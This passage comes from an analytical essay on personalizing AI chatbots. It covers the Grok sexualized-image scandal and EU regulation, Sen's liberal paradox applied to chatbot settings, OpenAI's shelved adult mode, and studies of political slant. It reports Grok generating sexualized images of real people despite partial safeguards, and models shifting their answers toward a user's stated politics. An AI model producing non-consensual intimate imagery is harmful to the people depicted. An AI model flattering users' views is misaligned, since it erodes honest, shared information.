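The safeguards had some effect. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by January 13 and 14. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics reported that, as of January 20, people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals.

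Regulators reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. On the same day, the British regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act, including the duty to assess risks before making significant changes. California followed on January 14. Mann (2026) explained in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a site in the UK.

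The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's X Faces Fresh EU Probe* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who described an external effect when she asked whether X had treated people's rights "as collateral damage of its service".

The Commission had still not announced a decision by December 3, when the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the law works. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, noted that X had published three yearly risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Korinek and Balwit recommend impact assessments for AI, modeled on those for highways and pipelines.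 Such assessments are of little use if a company can choose which of its products to leave out. Korinek and Balwit also warn that operators may have too little incentive to look for the harm they cause.

### The European ban

On December 2, 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), companies may not sell or run such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, or go directly to court.

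The ban covers images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without their consent, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. A company can still offer a general image tool if it includes "adequate technical safeguards", such as ways to detect abuse. The ban itself still allows users to make sexual images of invented adults, or of real adults who consent. It therefore restricts choice much less than a ban on all sexual images would.

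The ban may also miss much of what Grok produced. Many of those pictures showed women in bikinis, which the ban may not cover if "intimate parts" means nudity. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, so its scope could still change. AI Forensics argued in January that rules limited to sexually explicit content are too narrow, giving the example of an AI-generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. People agree more on this issue than on most disputes about AI behavior, but they still disagree about which images the bound should cover.

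Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new law or should have enforced the one it had. The existing law, the Digital Services Act, did not cover Grok's app and website in January, according to AI Forensics, while the new ban covers the tool wherever people use it. But enforcement could fail again. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* relayed a warning from Tech Policy Press that many national authorities might lack the legal powers they need.

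### Bounds, liability and consent

The ban is a bound, so it is meant to stop the harm before it happens. Virkkunen defended this approach in a statement quoted in the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, saying that it is not nearly enough to remove images after the harm is done. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, likewise wanted companies to build in safeguards from the start, not add them later. This is convincing for pictures that thousands of people can copy in an hour. But a bound also stops harmless uses. For example, a rule against putting any real person in a bikini stops a woman from seeing how she would look in one she wants to buy.

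Liability leaves users free to choose and makes someone pay for the harm afterwards. Musk took this approach on January 3, when he said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what they generate. But a user who generates a harmful image may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. If victims recover their losses from only one such user in 1,000, those users as a group pay for only a thousandth of the harm.

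A company can pay damages more easily than a user, and it controls the software. If courts held it liable, it would probably restrict users, perhaps more strictly than the law requires, and so take over much of the choice from them. In January 2026, AI Forensics saw no clear way for victims in the EU to get a remedy from either the company or the user. The AI Act set no rules on civil liability for harmful outputs, and the EU's revised law on defective products might apply but was untested.

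Korinek and Balwit suggest taxing harms that don't justify a ban. In the 60/40 example with c = 0.01, each B setting lowers the A users' combined value by 0.6. A charge of 0.6 per B setting, shared among the A users, would restore each of them to 1 and leave each B user with 0.4. Everyone would be at least as well off as under the blunt rule, so this is again a Pareto improvement. At c = 0.02 the charge would be 1.2, and nobody who values caveats at 1 would pay it. Users make the choice themselves, but someone first has to measure c. X also charged a subscription fee for making images, but the money went to X and not to the women in the photographs, many of whom would have refused permission at any price.

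Consent works well when an output affects one identifiable person, since users can then make whatever that person agrees to, but it works badly when many people are affected. If 60 people each have a 99% chance of agreeing, independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 55%. With 600 people it is about 0.2%. Requiring everyone's consent would effectively ban almost anything that affects a large group.

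Attack of the Fanboy describes the researcher Silvia Semenzin's view that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove that the person in it consented, so that victims don't have to prove that they didn't. This seems right for intimate images, since someone who has permission can usually show it. For other pictures, requiring consent would give the subject too much power. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in its sample, about a third of them politicians, and a minister could use such a rule to forbid unflattering cartoons. The EU avoided this problem by requiring consent only for intimate content.

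### When the user is a parent

Gârbacea proposes a rule that behavior with external effects must stay the same for every user. The rule leads to the right answer for the Grok images but is harder to apply to advice.

Suppose a father has switched caveats off and asks whether his three-week-old baby's fever can wait until morning. His setting concerns style, but the baby could be harmed if the answer omits that a newborn with a fever needs a doctor right away. Gârbacea's scheme keeps safety-critical information the same for everyone, so the father can get the warning in one blunt sentence but can't switch it off. A setting for caveats therefore has to distinguish those that protect someone from those that merely qualify an answer, and people will disagree about which is which in less obvious cases.

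Suppose a father asks how strictly to punish his ten-year-old daughter for lying, or how to raise her in his religion. The advice may affect her for the rest of her life. Neither reading of the rule is acceptable here. Taken literally, it would require the same advice for every family, so a chatbot company would set standards for raising children all over the world. If the advice instead counts as private because the father makes the decision, the daughter's interests don't count at all.

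Korinek and Balwit want AI systems to respect the comparisons on which a society agrees, even where it disagrees about others. A society may agree, for example, that option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Nearly everyone thinks that a diabetic child should get insulin and that no parent should starve a child as a punishment. A chatbot could hold to those judgments with every parent and follow the father's own values on religion and chores. How much this protects the daughter depends on whose agreement counts. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so limits that the whole world accepted would probably protect children less than limits that a single country chose for itself.

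The literal rule is also too strict in ordinary life. A job applicant whose chatbot writes her an excellent cover letter lowers other applicants' chances. That is an external effect, but hardly anyone would want to require that every applicant have an equally good letter. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about companies, which may take customers from their rivals as long as they obey the law and consumers benefit. An external effect is a reason to ask whether a bound is needed, and the answer depends on whether the people affected have a claim to protection from it.

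Parents can also choose settings for their children's chatbots. If a mother sets her 15-year-old son's account not to discuss contraception, the user is the one who did not choose the setting. Gârbacea's distinction between effects on the user and effects on others doesn't settle whether the mother or the son should control the setting, because it depends on the assumption that users choose their own settings.

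## When people object to what others choose

A mother who blocks talk of contraception on her son's account is at least responsible for him, but people also object to what strangers do with their chatbots in private. A man may want no chatbot anywhere to write erotica, even though his own never does and he will never meet anyone whose chatbot does. This is a nosy preference, meaning a preference about what other people choose for themselves. The choice can still be divided, because a stranger's setting doesn't change what his own chatbot does, but dividing it leaves him unhappy. If his unhappiness counts against letting people choose this setting, the same kind of unhappiness counts against nearly every personal setting, because almost any of them will bother someone.

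### One book and two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of social choice can meet two requirements for every set of preferences people might have. The first is a modest form of liberty. At least two people must each get their way on at least one private matter, such as having pink walls even if most of their neighbors would prefer white. The second is the Pareto condition, which requires that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must not choose the one they all like less.

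His example involves a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long banned in Britain as obscene. Either the prude reads it (a), the lewd person reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | c: nobody reads it | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd person reads it |
| The lewd person | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd person reads it | c: nobody reads it |

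The prude would rather read the book himself than leave it to someone who would enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would like even more to see the prude read it, because "his desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude*, 2009).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Outcomes a and c differ only in whether the prude reads the book. That is his own business, and he prefers c, so society must not choose a.
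2. Outcomes b and c differ only in whether the lewd person reads it. He prefers b, so society must not choose c.
3. Both of them prefer a to b, so society must not choose b.

Private choice ranks c above a and b above c, while the Pareto condition ranks a above b, so the ranking is circular. Every outcome is therefore ruled out. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, points out that the proof relies on less than Arrow's theorem does, since it doesn't need the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

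### Two chatbots

Sen's readers have only one copy of the book between them. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that their choices are therefore not independent, because at most one of them can read it. The paradox can also arise when choices are independent, as chatbot settings are. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed this with an example of two hostile neighbors who each choose a color for their own house.

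Suppose the prude and the lewd person each have a chatbot with a switch for erotica. The prude gets 1 point of value if his own switch is off and 2 if the lewd person's is off. The lewd person gets 1 if his own switch is on and 2 if the prude's is on.

| The prude's switch | The lewd person's switch | Value to the prude | Value to the lewd person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 3 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2 | 2 |
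| Off | On | 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 0 | 3 |

The prude gains a point by switching erotica off, and the lewd person gains one by switching it on, whatever the other does. If each chooses for himself, each gets 1 point. Both would prefer the second row, where each has the setting he dislikes and gets 2 points. Personal settings can therefore give all users the setting they chose but an outcome they all like less than another available one.

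With only two people, this takes unusually strong feelings. If each values the other's switch at n instead of 2, the swap gives them n each rather than 1, so it helps only if n is greater than 1. Both would have to care more about the other person's chatbot than about their own, and hardly anyone feels that way about caveats.

In a large group, even mild objections to what others choose can leave everyone worse off when each person chooses for themselves. Suppose each of 100 users values having erotica at 1 but loses c for every other user who has it. For example, a woman might enjoy flirting with a chatbot but wish that everyone else spent their evenings with people. Each user gains by switching it on, so all 100 do, and each ends up with 1 − 99c. A ban would give each of them 0, so they would all prefer a ban if c is more than about 0.01.

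People rarely agree that completely. More often, the 60 users who don't want erotica also object to the 40 who do. Their disgust then lowers the total under personal settings by the same formula as when c stood for a harm, and if it is strong enough, a ban gives a higher total. Disgust and harm count the same in the formula, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to decide what c includes before calculating the total.

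Mishra applies Sen's theorem to RLHF and concludes that developers should build models for specific groups of users. But his example doesn't produce a cycle. Two people rank three answers about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. The first person's order is "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second's is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". If we respect the private choice Mishra assigns to each person, the combined ranking is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". This agrees with the only preference they share, for "complicated" over "fascist".

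Mishra's remedy also works only for people who aren't nosy. With separate models, each of the two can have their favorite answer, which satisfies both if they care only about their own chatbot. But the prude and the lewd person already had separate chatbots and still ended up with an outcome neither liked best.

### Leaving nosy preferences out

One reply to Sen is that nosy preferences shouldn't count. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. He thought that offense at another person's opinion is not on a par with that person's own feeling for it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse is not on a par with the owner's wish to keep it.

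The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave another reason in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone gets themselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Adding up everyone's preferences is supposed to treat people as equals, but he argued that it fails to do so when external preferences are included. Suppose one man wants erotic stories about a man and a woman, and another wants erotic stories about two men just as strongly. Their neighbors approve of the first man's taste and despise the second's. If the neighbors' feelings count, the first man may get his stories while the second does not.

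Leaving out nosy preferences also resolves Sen's paradox. If the prude cares only about what he reads himself, he doesn't mind whether the lewd person reads the book or no one does, as long as he doesn't read it himself. If the lewd person cares only about what he reads, he most prefers to read the book. So the lewd person reads it, and there is no other outcome that both would prefer.

One objection is that setting aside preferences about other people's choices discards kindness along with disgust. A woman may be worried about her brother, who spends his nights with a chatbot that praises him for not eating. Her preference is about what he chooses for himself, and ignoring her would be callous. But a developer can treat her worry as evidence that he is in danger without giving her a say over his settings, and that danger counts whether or not anyone else minds.

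Objections are harder to handle when they are moral claims rather than preferences. Suppose a man has his chatbot play the victim of a murder in his town, and her parents never find out. Someone who objects is claiming that this is wrong, not that he would feel better if it stopped. If he is right, the developer has a reason to refuse even if nobody minds, and if he is mistaken, his feelings add little to the case for refusing. Leaving his objection out of the total doesn't answer it. The developer still has to decide whether the behavior is wrong, which is the kind of judgment that personal settings were supposed to let it avoid. The abortion dispute raised the same difficulty.

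### Letting people trade

A second reply is to let people bargain. The prude could sign a contract to read the book if the lewd person doesn't. They would reach the outcome they both prefer, and neither could complain that his rights were violated, because both agreed. Gibbard proposed a weaker version of Sen's liberty condition that allows such deals. But one man would then be reading a book he hates to keep another from reading a book he would enjoy, and Sen considered this result illiberal, according to the passage on Crooked Timber.

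The bargain is also hard to keep. In the example with two chatbots, each side gains a point by secretly breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. To check compliance, the lewd person's chatbot would have to report his settings to the prude, and he could still secretly use another company's chatbot. With one book, the prude wouldn't need a contract because he could take the copy before the lewd person got to it, but switching on his own chatbot doesn't stop anyone else from doing the same.

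Trading works best between people who know each other. A couple can agree that neither will flirt with a chatbot, and each has good reasons to keep the promise. Hundreds of millions of strangers can't negotiate like this.

### Giving up the Pareto condition

Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the Pareto condition, and that someone who holds them may have to give the condition up. This is less drastic than it sounds, because the condition counts people's agreement regardless of the reasons for it. The prude and the lewd person agree that a is better than b only because each wants to control what the other reads. Sen also hoped that people would come to respect one another's personal choices, which would make the conflict rare.

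*A Sort of Paretian Liberalism* develops a related idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated liberty as the freedom to fix certain personal features of the world. On this view, rights limit the options society may choose from. The prude fixes his switch at off and the lewd person fixes his at on, which leaves the group only one combination and nothing to rank. The Pareto condition still applies to matters that no individual controls, such as the default for new users. Chatbot settings already work much like this.

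The drawback is that a developer can no longer promise that personal settings make everyone better off by their own standards. It has to say instead that users are entitled to decide certain things for themselves, even when all of them would prefer a different result.

Giving up the Pareto condition isn't enough to defend personalized AI, because the condition applies only when everyone agrees, and in most disputes they don't. If 60 people object to a setting and 40 want it, a developer that has given up the condition still needs a reason not to count the 60 people's disgust. Only excluding nosy preferences provides that reason, at least for behavior that stays private. Gârbacea's claim that personalization is a Pareto improvement also depends on excluding them, because if the 60 people's disapproval counts, they are worse off than under a ban. Yampolskiy's exception for people who want others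 served worse doesn't cover this case, since most people who disapprove of erotica bear its readers no ill will.

Defenders of personalized AI have to agree with Mill that disapproval alone is not a reason to limit the settings someone else chooses for private use. That seems right for most of the things people argue about, including swearing, flirting and politics, but it is a moral position, not a neutral one.

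### OpenAI's plan for erotica

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults starting in December. According to PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI*, he presented this as part of treating adult users like adults. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

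The plan for ChatGPT's adult mode left the choice about erotica almost entirely to individual users. Divya (2025), in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*, reported that the mode would probably be off by default and available only to paying subscribers who switched it on, so nobody who disliked erotica would have to see any.

The adult mode never launched. OpenAI postponed it from December to the first quarter of 2026, and again in March. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said that other work mattered to more users, but that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). Android Authority reported that the company wanted to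 study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In early September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported no launch date, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied.

The objections came from inside the company and from people close to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the mode, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, employees and investors were concerned about risks to minors, unhealthy emotional dependence, and whether the product fit OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reported that Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president for product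 policy, also spoke out against it.

Most of these objections name a harm. Acting on the risk to minors is the easiest to justify, since Mill's principle never covered children. OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and The Decoder put the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If that rate held for all of them, the check would misjudge 12 million minors, although far fewer would have paid for a subscription and switched the mode on. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI later began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version without romantic language, starting in August 2026.

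Emotional dependence harms the user, an adult who asked for the erotica. Mill would have allowed warnings but not a ban. A company can reasonably be more cautious than Mill if its product weakens the user's ability to stop, because his later choices are then weaker evidence of what he wants. OpenAI lacked good evidence on how often that happens, which is a reason to do the research it announced.

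None of these reports attributes to anyone at OpenAI the view that erotica is simply wrong, though that doesn't prove nobody held it. People arguing inside a company have good reason to talk about harm, because that can persuade colleagues who don't share their morals. One way to tell whether someone objects to erotica because they think it's wrong, rather than because they think it's harmful, is to ask whether they would still object if age checks were perfect and a long study found no dependence.

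### The company's part

The worry about OpenAI's mission is different because it concerns what OpenAI should make. An engineer may think adults are free to read erotica and still not want to spend her career building a machine that writes it. Her preference is about her own work, so it isn't nosy. Likewise, a bookseller can refuse to stock a novel without stopping anyone from reading it.

A chatbot company is also closer to an author than to a bookseller, because its model writes each story on request. A user's right to read erotica doesn't give him a right to have a particular author write it. This supports OpenAI's freedom to refuse, whatever its reasons. Mill's principle doesn't count against that freedom, because declining to provide something isn't forbidding it.

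The argument weakens as a company's share of the market grows. Divya noted that Grok and several smaller AI tools already offered erotic conversations, so adults who wanted them could go elsewhere. If every large company refused, perhaps because the same investors or payment firms objected, users would face something close to a ban that no legislature had passed. An employee's conscience would still justify her own refusal to work on the feature, but not a joint refusal by the whole industry.

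### How common nosy preferences are

The best evidence comes from a forum that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports what 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States thought about how chatbots should behave. Participants answered the same survey before and after reading background material, discussing proposals in small groups by video, and questioning experts. About 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar, and users and non-users mostly agreed.

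| Proposal (percentage in favor after the discussions) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |
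| Let informed users get answers that some people might find offensive, from any chatbot | 50 | 42 | 51 | 51 |

People were more willing to support freedom in general than the freedom to have a romance with a chatbot. In Brazil, support fell from 64% to 38% when the proposal mentioned romance, even though that version also required users to be informed. Discussion didn't change many opponents' minds. In Germany, support for allowing romance rose from 26% to 37%, but opposition stayed at about 50%. The share of people who were undecided or in the middle fell by a similar amount to the rise in support.

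Some people who want chatbots trained for friendly companionship only may still be willing to let others have a chatbot romance. In Brazil, 78% wanted that training and 64% wanted users free to do anything legal, so at least 42% favored both. Some of them may have been thinking of a default that users could change. The share who opposed letting informed users have a romance, between 43% and 51%, is a better guide to how many would restrict other adults than the three-quarters who wanted companionship-only training.

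Even that share mixes nosy preferences with fears of harm, because the survey didn't ask for reasons. One person can have both. At a session that Democracy Technologies observed, a participant found the idea of romance with a chatbot creepy, then added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. The survey can also miss nosy preferences, since someone may dislike what others do and still think they should be free to do it.

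Between 52% and 67% of the survey's participants opposed letting people use a chatbot to help them in a relationship without telling the other person, which would deceive that person. Opposition to a chatbot romance, which deceives nobody, was 7 to 20 points lower. This is limited evidence that participants gave weight to effects on others, but many would have restricted private behavior too. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) found that 63.3% of respondents wanted limits on AI's ability to generate specific content, but that question is too broad to separate content that hurts someone from content that people merely dislike.

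A better survey would describe an adult stranger who uses a chatbot for erotica in private, and ask whether respondents mind. It would then ask whether they would still mind if minors could not get access and researchers had found no lasting harm. Those who still minded would have a nosy preference or a moral objection. The survey could separate objections to the user from objections to the company by asking whether a different company could acceptably provide the service, and whether the law should forbid it.

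A survey should measure how strongly people feel about the settings on other people's chatbots, because whether Sen's paradox arises between two users depends on it. Researchers could ask respondents whether they would accept a setting they dislike on their own chatbot if that changed the setting on a stranger's. Anyone who says yes cares more about the stranger's chatbot than their own.

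## What happens to shared information when answers differ by user

Personalized chatbots can leave people with less common ground to argue from, even when they don't object to each other's settings. Suppose a woman and her neighbor both ask how tariffs have affected the country, and her answer focuses on prices while his focuses on factory jobs. When they argue about tariffs the next day, each may think the other has missed the point.

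### Why common facts are a shared good

Suppose a town's voters have to decide whether to borrow money for a new school. Ten facts bear on the decision, such as the cost per household and the number of children in temporary classrooms. Each voter asks a chatbot, whose answer is accurate but has room for only five. If everyone gets the same five, any two voters have five facts in common. If each voter gets five at random, two voters share 2.5 on average. If supporters of the school get the five facts in its favor and opponents get the other five, a supporter and an opponent share none.

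In a town of 100 voters, tailoring a chatbot's answer to one voter affects only the 99 pairs of voters that include her, or 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. Tailoring everyone's answer affects every pair. Everyone in town benefits from a public argument based on shared information, including people who did nothing to sustain it, so no single voter has much reason to give up an answer that suits her to preserve it. The same is true of shared terms. If one chatbot writes about "undocumented migrants" and another about "illegal immigrants", their users may argue about the words before they discuss the policy.

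Tailored answers also have an advantage, because the town as a whole learns all ten facts, including the five that nobody would learn from common answers. Voters could pool what they know, so the harm depends on whether people who know different facts still talk to and believe one another.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this argument in *Republic.com* (2001), a book about people who filter their own news. He thought a democracy needs people to come across material they didn't choose and to share a range of experiences. He also pointed out that people tend to pass on useful things they learn, but don't consider that benefit to others when deciding what to read.

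Friedman expected private choice to protect political agreement by leaving voters fewer issues to settle together. Sunstein's argument implies that private choice can also reduce the common ground they rely on to settle the rest. Both can be true because the effect depends on what people choose. Neighbors can wear different ties and still discuss a school, but it helps if they have read about the same one.

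### ChatGPT before and after the midterms

The best evidence on whether answers differ by user comes from two field audits around the US midterm elections of November 2026. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). Between October 31 and November 3, each user installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of political questions through their own account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, whom to vote for given a priority such as the cost of living, and local election news.

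The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, so two answers under the same setting show how much the slant varies by chance. Only a larger difference between the two settings can be attributed to memory. Participants had told the researchers about their politics beforehand, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, which had only what it had picked up from earlier conversations.

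Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The judges compared the four answers to each question side by side, in random order, without knowing which had used memory. About a week after the vote, from November 11 to 14, Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users in the same states, putting the questions in the past tense where that made sense.

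| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 160 | 167 |
| Difference in slant due to memory, beyond chance variation | 0.12 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (p < 0.001) |
| Shift toward the user's own party | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Voting-advice answers that suggested a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the first audit, memory moved Democrats' answers 0.11 SD toward the Democratic side and Republicans' answers 0.08 SD toward the Republican side, though the Republican shift was not statistically clear by itself. Together, these shifts moved the two parties' answers 0.19 SD apart. That is about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, since the researchers equate 0.12 SD with roughly 0.1 points.

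That is a small gap. Turning memory on moved the answer at least a point toward the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point away in 14%. Many users would therefore see a shift away from their party, or none. Memory mattered most for questions about local news, such as what happened at a particular rally. On those, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers under the same setting.

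The shift toward the user's party in the second audit is not clearly different from zero, but this doesn't show that the effect went away, since 0.08 is close to 0.10 and in the same direction. The researchers call both sets of results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method and the data.

AI judges may be slanted, but a constant slant cancels out when the same judge compares two answers to the same question. Some evidence also doesn't depend on AI judges, such as which candidate an answer lists first. With memory on, the share of answers to Democratic users that listed the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. For Republican users, the share fell from 59% to 56%, which could be chance.

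The second audit also found a change unrelated to personalization. Before the vote, ChatGPT almost never told users whom to choose. Afterwards, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it suggested a candidate in 5.5% of its answers, usually a Democrat. The rate was the same with memory on or off. ChatGPT also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that it had previously cited in 78% of its answers to such questions. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense in the questions.

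The slant common to all users' answers may matter more than the differences memory adds. On a set of news questions that appeared in both audits, the average score was about −0.9, almost a full point toward the Democratic side. That is five to six times the 0.16 gap that memory opened between the parties. But the average is much less reliable than the gap, because the judges' own slant doesn't cancel out of it and the events may have reflected badly on one side.

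The audits could also have missed some personalization. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often access a user's name, rough location and usage data. And everybody asked the same questions, written by political scientists, whereas ordinary users choose their own words.

### When the model is told the user's politics

Laboratory tests find shifts that look much larger. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models at the University of Campinas in Brazil, using 56 pairs of opposing left-leaning and right-leaning statements about Brazilian politics. The models rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one condition, the models received no information about the user. In the other two, they received a single sentence saying that the user identified with the political left or with the right.

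The researchers scored each model from −4 to 4 by comparing how strongly it agreed with the two statements in each pair. A model that strongly agreed with every right-leaning statement and strongly disagreed with every left-leaning one would score 4. All 21 models moved toward the user's side. 20 scored left of the midpoint when they had no information about the user, and the vast majority of models moved to the right of it when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions.

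A small shift doesn't necessarily mean that a model has firm views. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shifted the least, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever was asking. It must therefore have agreed with both contradictory statements in at least 80% of the pairs.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called POLI-SHIFT and reports results for ten models on ten contentious topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part, the models received a short biography of the user before a survey question. Eight of them completed this part with enough usable answers. Their answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

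Expressing these gaps as shares of their scales doesn't make them comparable, because the two scores measure different things. The Princeton gap is about 3% of the distance from −3 to 3, while the POLI-SHIFT gaps are 15 to 37% of the distance from 1 to 5. In this part of POLI-SHIFT, the score records which option the model picked, and a change from "agree" to "disagree" counts as two points. The Princeton judges scored long answers, averaging 731 words before the election, that usually set out both candidates' positions. The order and examples in such an answer can change while its score moves only a fraction of a point. Converting the gaps to standard deviations doesn't solve the problem, because a standard deviation depends on how much the scores in a particular study vary. The same 0.16 points would be 0.08 SD in a study whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.

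There are also good reasons to expect larger shifts in the laboratory. The laboratory models were given an explicit statement of the user's politics, while ChatGPT had to infer the user's politics from old conversations. According to ChatGPT's own responses, only 41% of the first audit's participants had talked to it about politics, elections or government. The UNICAMP and POLI-SHIFT researchers also queried the models directly, without the instructions and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer product. Finally, a model can't give a qualified answer when it must choose one of five options.

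Even among laboratory tests, results depend heavily on the method. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant. Most models hardly changed their yes-or-no answers, even when the researchers added a list of positions on specific issues. Putting four political questions with sample answers into the user's message changed the answers much more, especially with larger and newer models. A test that uses a one-line label is therefore weak evidence of what months of stored conversation would do. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes MIT research which found that the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints.

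The other parts of POLI-SHIFT matter more for shared information because they involve no personal data. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The wording alone moved the answers by 0.74 points on average across all ten models. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven models whose developers publish the trained parameters, and in 4.2% for the other three. Building a political assumption into the question moved the answers by 1.14 points. These effects also appeared when models wrote short free-text answers.

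Two neighbors who talk differently can get different accounts of immigration from a chatbot, even if it has no stored information about either of them. Switching memory off would therefore not give everyone the same answers. The Princeton audits held the wording fixed to isolate the effect of memory, so they probably understate how much political answers differ in ordinary use.

### Evidence that chatbots draw people together

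*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Burn-Murdoch, Financial Times, March 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots using tens of thousands of responses on policy and social beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). All of the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions, Grok toward the center-right and OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek toward the center-left. On average, this held even for hardliners on both sides when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

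In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch pointed out that the users in this analysis were AI simulations, and that Burn-Murdoch had calculated each one's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. The study Burn-Murdoch cited for this had tested models that were trying to persuade people, and according to Rosen-Birch it doesn't support a general 20% shift.

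The formula is still useful for seeing what the argument depends on. Take two users with opinions at −3 and +3.

| Answers the two users get | Their opinions afterwards | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | −2.4 and +2.4 | 4.8 |
| −1 and +1 | −2.6 and +2.6 | 5.2 |
| −3 and +3 | −3 and +3 | 6 |

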